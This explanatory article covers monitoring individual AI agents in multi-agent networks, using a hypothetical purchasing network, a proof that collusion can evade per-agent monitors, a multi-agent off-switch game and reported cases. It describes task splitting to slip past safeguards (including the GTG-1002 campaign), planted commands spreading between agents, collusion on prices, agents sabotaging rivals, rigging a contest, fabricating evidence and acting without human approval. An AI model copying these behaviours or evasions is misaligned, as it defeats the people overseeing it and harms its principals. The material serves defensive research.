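# Monitoring single AI agents inside multi-agent networks

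## What does it mean to monitor one agent among many?

Monitoring an AI agent means watching what it does in real use, so that somebody can stop harm, repair it, or at least explain it afterwards. The simplest case is a single agent working for a single user. Agents now also work in groups, where they hand each other parts of a task, write to the same files, and exchange messages with agents that other organisations run. Watching one member of such a group is still useful, but it isn't enough to tell whether the group is doing harm. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents".

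### Agents and the records they leave

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and sending messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this process as a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out (a web search, a payment, an edit to a file), the result goes back into the model, and the loop starts again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. The exact cutoff for what counts as an agent is a matter of convention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products. To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps (with at least three tool calls of its own), change things in its environment, and cope with loosely specified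 tasks.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its subagents are other agents it starts to do parts of its task. Many copies of one model can run at once, and each counts as a separate agent because it has its own inputs and history. A safety test of the model is therefore not enough to predict how a particular copy will behave after three days of messages from other agents.

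Each run leaves a trajectory, the full record of that agent's inputs, reasoning, messages, tool calls and outputs. The reasoning part is the chain of thought, text that the model writes before it acts or answers. A trace links the records of several agents and tools, so that a reader can follow one request through all of them. (In their 2026 report Reid and colleagues use "trace" for the record of a single agent too, so the word needs checking from source to source.)

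A monitor is a person or a program, often an AI model, that reads agents' records and can raise an alarm. A per-agent monitor judges each agent from its trajectory alone, while a network-level monitor looks at the records of several agents together, or at the environment they share.

### How common agent groups are

Multi-agent systems are already common in software development. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let a coding agent delegate work to subagents that run in parallel (*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, 2026). The "agent swarm" of the Kimi models spreads a task over up to 100 subagents in version K2.5 and up to 300 in K2.6, according to *Avalon-M1* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports a case in which sixteen copies of Claude wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines over some 2,000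 sessions. Adding agents is not always worth the cost, though. On randomly drawn programming tasks, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* found that programs written with subagents passed roughly 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests but cost up to 3.8 times as much as those written by a single agent.

Coordinated groups of agents are much less common outside software. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that companies rarely build agents to coordinate with each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the deployment of agents of any kind in single digits across nearly all business functions in 2025. The most direct figure comes from a Deloitte survey, reported by Inc. Russia, in which about 15% of 501 executives described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents in their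 companies. The executives were describing their own firms and may well have overstated this use. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%, but these figures don't measure whether the agents work in groups.

So it is accurate to call these networks "common" in coding and premature to do so in most other work. But networks also form without anyone designing them. As the Australian report points out, two employees' agents can interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase. A firm that thinks it is monitoring separate assistants may therefore already have a network.

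### A purchasing network

A hypothetical firm buys its equipment through four agents. The planner receives a staff request, such as one for forty laptops for a new office, and divides up the work. The researcher, a subagent that the planner starts, looks for suppliers, asks them for quotations and writes a comparison to a shared file store. The payer places orders and transfers money, up to €10,000 per order without a human signature. The checker compares each order with the plan and with a list of approved suppliers before the payer transfers any money.

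The firm is the principal of all four agents. Some suppliers reply through their own sales agents. The suppliers are the principals of those agents, and the firm cannot read their trajectories. If the firm wants to know about the payer in particular, the payer is the focal agent, and all the other agents, inside and outside the firm, are its background population.

Giving an agent a bank account is a realistic scenario. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 published tools for agents, found that tools that let an agent change something, rather than read or reason, rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. It identifies financial transactions as a fast-growing area of potentially high-stakes actions.

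### Testing an agent and watching it

The firm can learn about its payer through evaluation and monitoring. An evaluation is a test under conditions that the tester chooses. The tester might connect the payer to a simulated bank, give it 200 invoices, 100 of them forged, and count how many forgeries it pays. The tester knows the right answer for every invoice, can repeat the test after each change, and loses no money. Monitoring means watching the payer in real use, where nobody has marked the forged invoices, new kinds of forgery appear, and a missed forgery costs real money. But monitoring shows how the payer behaves under real conditions, including whatever the other agents are doing that day.

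The literature does not always distinguish monitoring from evaluation. Reid and colleagues count continuous monitoring as part of evaluation in their 2026 report. In their earlier report, they note that in risk management "evaluation" instead means deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

Measurements from real use also mean something different when an agent uses subagents. Anthropic tracks how long Claude Code works between starting and stopping as a rough measure of its autonomy, but warns that subagents tend to shorten these turns by working in parallel. A short turn may therefore include more activity than a longer turn without subagents.

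### Where the evidence can lie

Suppose the firm has paid €36,000 for forty laptops and the supplier turns out not to exist. An investigator could look in six places and learn quite different things from each.

The narrowest unit to monitor is a single action, such as the payer sending €9,000 to an account it had never used. A simple rule can flag this payment, but firms pay new suppliers all the time, so it may be legitimate, and most actions are ambiguous in this way.

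The payer's trajectory gives the action some context. In it, the planner's instruction describes the supplier as approved, and the payer accepts that description without question in its reasoning. Judging by this trajectory alone, the payer did its job.

The next place to monitor is the link between two agents. Reid and colleagues use "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, whether a message, a software call or a file. The researcher had written that the supplier *claimed* to be on the approved list, but the planner passed on that it *was* on the list. A monitor that reads only the payer's trajectory misses this change because it doesn't have the researcher's message, while one that compares the two messages can detect that the planner restated a claim as fact.

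Agents also affect each other through shared resources, without sending any messages. The Australian report recounts a clear example from 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work in a shared digital environment. OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, it created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The decisive evidence was who had created the file and from what. In the purchasing network, the equivalent of that file is a new line in the list of approved suppliers.

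Some patterns appear only across the whole population. One researcher run that recommends an unknown supplier is unremarkable, but it is notable if thirty out of fifty do so in the same week. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, classifies collusion and cascading failures as population-level phenomena for this reason, and cautions that oversight built for individual agents may not scale to many.

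The last evidence to appear is the outcome in the world, which in this case is that the laptops do not arrive. This is often the strongest evidence because it does not depend on what the agents recorded about themselves, but by then the money has gone.

A per-agent monitor has access to the agent's actions, its trajectory and its end of each link to other agents. Anything else requires somebody to collect records from several places and know which ones belong to the same purchase.

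### Five network harms

A network harm depends on how agents interact and not only on what one of them does. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines a related notion, emergent behaviour, as behaviour of a whole system that arises through interaction and that nobody can deduce from the single components. That definition is stricter than monitoring needs. The missing laptops can be fully explained by comparing the records, yet the harm passed through every agent unnoticed. Five kinds of network harm recur.

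| Harm | How it arises | Case in the purchasing network |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of a bad instruction | An agent takes in a planted command and passes it on to others | A quotation orders any agent reading it to treat the supplier as approved; the researcher copies the line and the payer obeys it |
| Cascading error | An agent accepts another agent's mistake as valid and builds on it | The researcher overlooks that keyboards come in boxes of ten, and the payer orders 400 instead of 40 |
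| Harmful task split into harmless-looking parts | Several agents or runs each take a step that is acceptable alone | Four payer runs each order ten laptops for €9,000, and nobody signs for the €36,000 purchase |
| Collusion | Agents coordinate, without authorisation, against the interest of their principals or the public | The sales agents of two suppliers keep their prices equally high, though neither supplier asked for it |
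| Conflict | Agents pursue goals that cannot all succeed | The planner must deliver by Friday and the checker must cut costs; they cancel each other's orders until Friday has passed |

Bad instructions and errors both travel along links, but they look different in the records. An instruction tells its reader to do something, so a monitor can search for text in that form. This can be harder with prompt infection, a self-replicating variety described by Reid and colleagues, because compromised agents may alter the text as they pass it on. An error looks like any other piece of data. Reid and colleagues also cite a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic, an arrangement similar to the purchasing network. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the mistakes that reached them.

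The checker may miss errors because it shares blind spots with the agents it checks. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied run on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Agents can collude just by observing each other's prices, without a plan or a secret message, which leaves no incriminating text for a monitor to find. Conflict can arise even when one organisation controls every agent, because each department may give its agent a reasonable goal and nobody reconciles them. Conflict is probably the easiest of the five to see, since repeated cancellations appear in the order log.

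### How good is an alarm?

Monitors rely on signals. A signal is any recorded quantity whose value differs, on average, between harmful and harmless activity, such as the age of a supplier's bank account. Because the difference holds only on average, some harmless purchases will look suspicious and some harmful ones will not. Three numbers describe a monitor's performance. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

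Say the purchasing network handles 10,000 purchases a month, of which 20 are harmful, and a monitor has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 18 of the 20. It also flags about 100 of the 9,980 harmless purchases. Precision is 18 out of 118, or about 15%, so more than five alarms in six are false. In general, if *p* is the share of cases that are harmful,

precision = (true-positive rate × *p*) ÷ (true-positive rate × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

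When *p* is small, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Catching all 20 harmful purchases would raise precision only to about 17%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 64%.

Groups of agents make this worse. If each of the four agents has its own monitor with the same 1% false-positive rate, and the monitors err independently, the chance that a harmless purchase sets off at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. That is about 390 false alarms a month. If a harmful purchase shows in only one agent's trajectory, the number of catches hardly changes, so precision falls to about 4%. The firm could require two monitors to agree before anyone investigates, which would leave about six false alarms a month but miss nearly every harm that shows in only one trajectory.

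All three numbers also depend on what counts as a case. Scoring the four orders of €9,000 separately gives the monitor four correct answers, because each order is labeled harmless and the monitor flagged none of them, but scoring them as one purchase gives it one miss.

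## Can every agent look harmless while the group does harm?

Four laptop orders of €9,000 each stay under the payer's €10,000 limit, yet together they move €36,000 without a signature. A property is compositional if a group has it whenever every member has it. Writing only in English is compositional, but staying under €10,000 is not, because amounts below the limit can add up to more than it.

Many safety properties seem to be like the spending limit. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) argues that a group can lack safety properties that all its members have, and can have dangerous capabilities that none of them has. He adds that every current monitoring protocol he knows of reads the trajectories of individual agents.

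Tests of the member agents may not predict what the group will do, and the members' records may not reveal what the group has done. The second problem is worse for a monitor, and a very small example is enough to prove that it can happen.

### A proof with two coins

Suppose the sales agents of two suppliers each quote a firm a price for the same laptop every week. Each quotes either €800 (written 0) or €900 (written 1), and the firm buys from the cheaper one. In the harmless case, both agents choose at random, with equal odds and independently of each other. In the harmful case, the first agent still chooses at random, but the second copies its price. Real sales agents don't set prices at random, but assuming they do keeps the arithmetic simple.

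The copying costs the firm money. When the agents choose independently, both ask for €900 in one week out of four, so the firm pays €825 on average. When the second copies the first, both ask for €900 in one week out of two, and the average rises to €850.

Here are ten weeks of quotes:

| Agent | Quotes | Weeks in agreement with the first agent |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 | |
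| Second agent, choosing independently | 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 6 |
| Second agent, copying | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 10 |

Someone who saw only one of the last two rows couldn't tell whether the agent was copying. There are 1,024 possible rows of ten digits. An agent that chooses at random produces each of them with probability 1/1,024, and so does an agent that copies a random row. The records available to a per-agent monitor therefore have the same distribution in both cases. If the monitor flags 5% of the harmless runs, it will also flag 5% of the harmful ones. A more intelligent monitor would do no better, because the record doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart. When the true-positive and false-positive rates are equal, precision equals the share of all runs that are harmful. With 20 harmful runs in 10,000, that is 0.2%, the same as the firm would get by picking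 runs at random.

A monitor that reads both records can flag every run in which the agents agree in all ten weeks. Copying always produces that result, while independent agents produce it with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 runs. In the same 10,000 runs, this monitor catches all 20 harmful ones and raises about ten false alarms, so its precision is about 67%. With twenty weeks of quotes instead of ten, its false-positive rate drops below one in a million.

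The firm could keep its per-agent monitors and detect copying by comparing their alarms, though neither monitor is useful by itself. Suppose each monitor raises an alarm when its agent's latest quote is €900. If the second agent is copying the first, the two alarms always match. If the agents are independent, only one alarm sounds half the time. But whoever compares the alarms is using information from both agents and has therefore built a crude network-level monitor.

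### What the proof assumes

The proof holds only if nothing else in either record reveals the link. But the second agent has to learn the first agent's quote somehow. If its trajectory contains an instruction to match the other supplier, a monitor can find the link from that record alone.

A full trajectory doesn't always reveal the link. Suppose that in both cases the second agent follows a number in a market feed. In the harmless case the number is random, and in the harmful case somebody has arranged for it to be the first agent's quote. Either way, the second agent's trajectory shows it reading a number and following it, so a monitor would have to know where the number came from to tell the cases apart.

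A per-agent monitor's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between that agent's records in harmful and harmless runs, which measures how much the two sets of records differ. In the coin example this distance is zero, but even small weekly differences add up over a run. If a copying agent mentions the other supplier's quote in its chain of thought in 5% of weeks, and an honest agent never does, then a monitor that searches for such mentions detects copying in 40% of ten-week runs with no false alarms. If the copying agent mentions the quote in 30% of weeks, the monitor detects copying in 97% of runs.

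The monitor that reads both records relies on the assumption that honest agents choose independently. But two honest agents that react to the same news would also agree, so hidden coordination is hard to prove from agreement alone.

### Permissions that are safe only apart

Harm can also come from what agents are able to do together. Suppose the firm's researcher may add suppliers to the approved list but can't pay anyone, and the payer may pay approved suppliers but can't edit the list. Neither can pay a supplier that doesn't exist on its own, but together they can if the researcher adds the fake supplier to the list and the payer then pays it.

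Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves in general that two agents may reach a forbidden capability by combining what they have, even if neither can reach it alone. One capability that requires two others at once is enough to make this possible. Spera, who has a provisional patent on a method for checking such combinations, concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. Accountants have long known about the problem too, which is why the person who approves an invoice usually can't also pay it.

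The check starts with everything the agents can do between them, adds whatever those capabilities jointly make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the forbidden capability is on the final list, the group is unsafe. A computer can do this quickly, but somebody first has to write down every rule about which capabilities enable which others. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of tool use and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. So combinations of this kind are common in ordinary work, though the figure doesn't show how many are dangerous.

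It is hard to write a complete set of rules for agents that can write and run their own programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, call an agent unsafe if it ever instructs its computer to run a program that behaves like a known dangerous one. They prove that no algorithm can correctly predict whether every agent is safe by this definition. Their example is an agent that runs one program and then, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting what this agent will do requires predicting whether an arbitrary program will finish, which Turing showed to be impossible in general. Limits on memory and running time make the prediction possible in principle, but the calculation can still take too long to be practical. Franco and Gershenson add that agents proved safe individually can still be unsafe in a group.

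These worst-case results rule out a method that works for every conceivable agent, but a firm with four agents and a short list of permitted tools needs much less than that. The results also suggest that grouping agents is only part of the difficulty, since a general guarantee is impossible even for one agent with an unrestricted computer.

### Agents that defer alone but not together

Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when every agent in it is.

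They start from a model of a single agent that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). The agent can act, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. Acting is worth some amount *u* to everyone, and the agent is unsure what *u* is. Switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the human, who knows *u*, approves the action with probability

e^(*u*/β) ÷ (e^(*u*/β) + 1),

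where a larger β means a more error-prone human. Waiting has the advantage that the human stops most harmful actions and the disadvantage that the human sometimes blocks good ones. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be worth at least as much as acting or switching off. If its beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is true exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. In other words, an unsure agent asks and a confident one doesn't.

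A marketing manager might oversee two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, so the joint value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. With σ = 1 and β = 1, the threshold for deferring is 0.5. If the other agent is off, each agent slightly prefers to wait, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching.

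When the two agents interact, they don't both keep waiting. If both wait, the first agent expects a payoff of 0.39, but it could get 0.41 by launching its campaign without permission. Once it does, the second agent expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. The first agent has no reason to go back to waiting, which would lower its expected payoff from −0.10 to −0.18. Both launching is the only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of definite choices that neither agent would want to change on its own.

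Each agent worries that if it waits, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Neither objects to oversight itself. Agrawal and colleagues show that the key factor is an agent's uncertainty about its marginal contribution, the difference its action makes given what the other agent does. When the second agent launches, the first agent's marginal contribution has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, which puts the threshold at 0.16. Sharing the budget has reduced the first agent's uncertainty much more than its expected gain, so it has less reason to ask.

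Agents that are corrigible alone stay corrigible together, however many there are, if their joint value is simply the sum of their separate values. Small departures from that sum can make them lose corrigibility. An agent with μ = 0.4 defers, but if acting together brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55 and it stops deferring. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under many other payoff rules. Their analysis covers two agents and one human, with simultaneous choices, no communication and fixed beliefs. Expectations also matter in such games. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues described two national cyber-defence systems that each receive 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are stable, and a system that expects the other to act does best by acting as well.

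It's hard to know how much of this applies to agents built on language models, which may not weigh expected payoffs at all. The only earlier study of the multi-agent problem that Agrawal and colleagues know of is *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), which analyses two special two-player cases. The original result can fail even for one agent. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that small changes, such as repeating the game or attaching a penalty to human feedback, can produce an agent that doesn't defer.

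For monitoring, though, this kind of failure is much less troubling than the copied quotes. An agent that launches a campaign over the manager's objection does so in its own trajectory, where a per-agent monitor can detect it. The earlier test fails because the other agent was switched off, so the agent being tested waited. The firm can also remove the option. If the bank won't release the money for a €12,000 order without a signature, the payer can't skip it.

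### A campaign split among subagents

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with humans stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

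Like the planner in the laptop purchase, the attackers' system divided each operation into small technical tasks and passed them to subagents. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the subagents lacked the context that would have revealed its purpose.

The case is good evidence that such splitting happens, but it doesn't show that the splitting alone defeated the safeguards. The attackers also claimed to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests, and Anthropic's account doesn't separate the effect of that lie from the effect of dividing up the work. Many of the tasks probably looked ambiguous rather than innocent, since security firms do probe networks for weaknesses. The evidence also comes from one company's investigation of its own product.

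Anthropic eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained, a pattern no single task could show. At the peak, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second, a pace no human team could match. Seeing that pace also requires counting requests across many tasks. Anthropic took another ten days to map the full extent of the operation.

Anderson sees the campaign as a clear case in which monitoring failed because the harmful task was split up. He also cites Makins and colleagues, who showed that monitoring individual agents' trajectories fails against such attacks.

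### When one trajectory is enough

The coin proof shows that a group can do harm while every record looks innocent. It doesn't estimate how often this happens, and there is a good case that it's unusual. Agents built on language models record far more than a 0 or a 1 each week. Their records include their instructions, their reasons and their messages to one another, any of which can expose a link between agents. The agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 openly cited their peers' behaviour in their reasoning, and OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for those runs.

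Groups of agents sometimes behave differently from their members, but not always. Anderson cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. He also cites results from Anthropic suggesting that a coordinated swarm finds about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents do with the same amount of computation. "Safety is not compositional" is therefore a sound warning against assuming that safe agents will form a safe group, but it doesn't reliably predict how any particular property will change in a group, so someone still has to test each one.

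Whether every agent can look harmless depends largely on what each one knows. An agent that has joined a plan knows about it and could reveal it, but a subagent given only one part of a task may have nothing incriminating to write down, even if its reasoning is honest. The Hugging Face agents were closer to the first case, and GTG-1002's subagents were closer to the second.

Whether watching one agent is enough also depends on whether the harm lies in something that agent did or in a relation between agents. A planted command in a supplier's quotation is suspicious on its own, so a monitor can find it from the researcher's trajectory alone. To notice matching prices, a monitor has to compare agents. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) gives the example of two agents that jointly distort prices in an online marketplace without doing anything explicitly illegal. A monitor that checks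 each agent against a list of rules would miss this because neither agent breaks a rule.

Even real evidence in a single trajectory may be too weak to use. If 20 of 10,000 purchases are harmful, and a certain remark appears in 30% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones, alarms based on that remark would be wrong about 94% of the time. The firm may reasonably stop reading them.

A firm can measure this for its own network using past runs that it knows were harmful or harmless, with some of each. A reviewer judges each trajectory separately, then judges the linked trajectories together, with the same false-positive rate both times. If linked review catches no more harm than separate review, per-agent monitoring is adequate for harms of that kind. If separate review does no better than chance and linked review does, the firm has the same problem as the buyer with the two sales agents,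 and a better per-agent monitor won't help.

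## What do tests before deployment say about an agent's behaviour in a network?

A new agent has no past runs for a firm to review. If the firm wants to replace its payer with a newer model, it has to find out how that model behaves alongside the planner, researcher and checker before letting it handle real money. The obvious way is to try the new payer in a copy of the network connected to a simulated bank.

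### The substitution test

The firm first fixes a background population: the same planner, researcher and checker, with the same instructions, tools and simulated suppliers every time. It runs this network many times with the new payer, which is the focal agent. Then it puts a reference agent in the payer's place, changes nothing else, and runs the network again. The reference could be the payer that the firm uses today. The result is a difference between two harm rates:

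effect of the substitution = harm rate with the focal agent − harm rate with the reference agent.

The harm rate is the share of runs that end in a harm the firm defined beforehand, such as a payment to a supplier that doesn't exist. It counts harm regardless of which agent caused it. For example, a new payer might sound so confident that the checker stops looking up suppliers. Scoring only the payer's own actions would miss this effect.

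Suppose 24 of 200 runs with the new payer end in harm (12%), against 8 of 200 with the old one (4%). The difference is 8 percentage points. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.053,

or about 5 points. The new payer is almost certainly worse in this network, but the firm can't tell whether it adds 3 harmful runs in every 100 or 13. Halving the margin would take four times as many runs.

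The 200 has to be the number of runs, not agents. Agents in the same run read each other's messages, so they tend to go wrong together. If the firm tested ten large networks with twenty payers each, it would still have 200 payers, but one false entry in a supplier list could mislead all twenty payers in a network. In the worst case, where the payers in a network always succeed or fail together, the firm would have only ten observations of each model. With the same two harm rates, the margin would be about 24 points, so a difference of 8 points would be very weak evidence that the models differ.

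The result also depends on which other agents were in the test. If the firm later installs a checker that looks up every supplier in a public register, both payers might cause harm in 1% of runs, and the difference between them would vanish. With a less careful planner, the difference could double. It could even change sign if the new payer questions bad instructions more often than the old one does. Testing with several populations of agents helps, but each one needs its own 400 runs.

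Tests can also miss rare harms. If 20 of 10,000 real purchases are harmful, a test on 200 ordinary purchases has a 67% chance of including no harmful ones. Testers therefore provoke harm, for instance by forging half the invoices. The 12% is then a share of provoked runs, so it is useful for ranking two payers but is a poor guide to how much money the firm will lose next month.

### Melting Pot

Research on game-playing agents used a similar design earlier. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced over 80 test scenarios for agents that learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds. In one world, players harvest apples that stop growing back if somebody picks a patch bare. Each scenario combines a substrate, which is the physical world and its rules, with a background population of other players.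 The agents being tested, called focal agents, may train in the substrate but never with the background population, so the test shows how they cope with unfamiliar players. Their score is their average reward, excluding the background players' rewards.

The suite's motivating example is a maker of self-driving cars that can't know in advance whether its cars will be rare or dominant on the road. The focal agents are a minority among the background players in "visitor" mode and the majority in "resident" mode. A third mode, "universalization", fills every place with copies of one agent to test what happens if everybody behaves that way. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the visitor and resident modes and lets a scenario assign different roles to the players. The new payer's test is a visitor-mode test with a single visitor.

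It matters whether agents are tested with unfamiliar companions. In one result, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with such companions than agents trained to maximise their own reward.

A high score does not prove that an agent is safe, because the agent can score highly by harming others. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the background population's rewards, which would reveal harm that affects others but not the focal agents. However, the original suite did not include language, which is how agents built on language models mostly influence each other.

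### One listener and four scouts

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is the closest recent match to a substitution test. A listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't observe. It relies on four scouts whose reports partly overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the listener that a source might be unreliable. The scouts are scripts, so every model tested as the listener faces the same background population.

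As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. (Mythos and Sonnet are lines of Anthropic's Claude models, and Mythos is the more capable.) Scripted scouts allow a controlled comparison, but they can't change their story when the listener begins to doubt them, as a real liar would.

### Groups of copies

In most of Anthropic's other experiments, all the agents in a group were instances of the same model. These universalization tests show how a group of Mythos 5 agents behaves, but not how one Mythos 5 agent would behave among other models.

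The largest conflict test ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. Three instances each had to convert the same Python program to a different programming language, so they couldn't all succeed. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, for instance by disabling their accounts or repeatedly shutting down their programs. About 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Anthropic modelled the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, so the test setup alone is unlikely to explain the conflict.

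But some episodes that ended in a "truce" included troubling conduct. Some Mythos agents locked the others out first and made peace later. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to find which language ran fastest, and in one of them the agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers conceded gracefully and abandoned what their users had asked for. A test that records only how each episode ended would count all of these episodes as successes.

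Another experiment gives unusually clear evidence that testing agents individually can mispredict how a group will perform. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all share favour the worse option, but each agent also has facts of its own that should tip the decision towards the better one. A single agent with all the facts chooses correctly nearly every time. In 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. This is a failure of competence, but a purchasing network would lose money in the same way if its researcher didn't mention that a supplier was doubtful.

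Anthropic also compared coordinated and independent searches for security flaws. In the coordinated search, 45 agents shared a forum and received the same instruction to examine 15 open-source projects. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (word fragments), or about ten flaws per million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. However, roughly half of the group's findings were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents, and Anthropic judges the two methods comparable within those directories. Only 12 flaws were found by both searches, so a developer that tested only independent agents would have estimated the rate of discovery fairly well but missed most of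 the flaws the group could find.

Agents found it harder to work together when they depended on each other's output. Groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build an online fantasy game, again with a shared forum. Eighty copies of Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the code but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this problem mainly by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still merged most of their work.

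In the market experiment, three to eight sellers had identical costs and instructions to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion. In the second case, matching prices alone are weak evidence, since honest sellers with the same costs might also charge the same price. How far prices stay above cost is better evidence, and detecting collusion from prices is a separate problem.

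Copies probably exaggerate such effects because they make very similar choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents competing for a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests in a single run, and it accepted 117. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and come from different developers. That is reasonable only up to a point, because so many commercial agents run on the same three model families.

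Groups that mix agents from different developers have their own problems. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the AI Village after it had grown to 27 agents from several developers. In a game where any agent might secretly be a saboteur, an agent running on DeepSeek mistook GPT-5's badly indented code for a hidden message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. Kozobarich describes the Village as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment, so it is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how often something happens.

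### An attack on a live platform

Most groups of agents in laboratory tests start without a shared past. But Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where over 100 agents had built up reputations and weeks of conversations. The agents ran on several GPT models, and each acted for a human. They posted in a forum, sent private messages, traded goods and paid each other. The researchers identified four network-level risks.

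| Risk | What happened on the platform |
|---|---|
| Propagation | One malicious message reached all six agents in the test group; each disclosed private data and passed the message on |
| Amplification | A false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence |
| Trust capture | Agents that tried to verify a claim received confirmation from identities that the attacker controlled, and many then disclosed private information |
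| Invisibility | An intermediary reworded a request for personal data, so the agent that answered had no sign of where it came from |

The malicious message returned to the first agent after six steps and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It had triggered more than 100 model calls, paid for by the people whose agents had received it. In the accusation case, the agent that posted the claim wrote 108 of the comments, and an agent that objected got more downvotes than upvotes.

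These are case studies, so they don't estimate how often harm occurs. Six agents passing on one message count as a single run, and a single run could show the message spreading through the whole group even if that happened only 5% of the time. There was also no reference agent, so the cases don't show whether other models would have done better.

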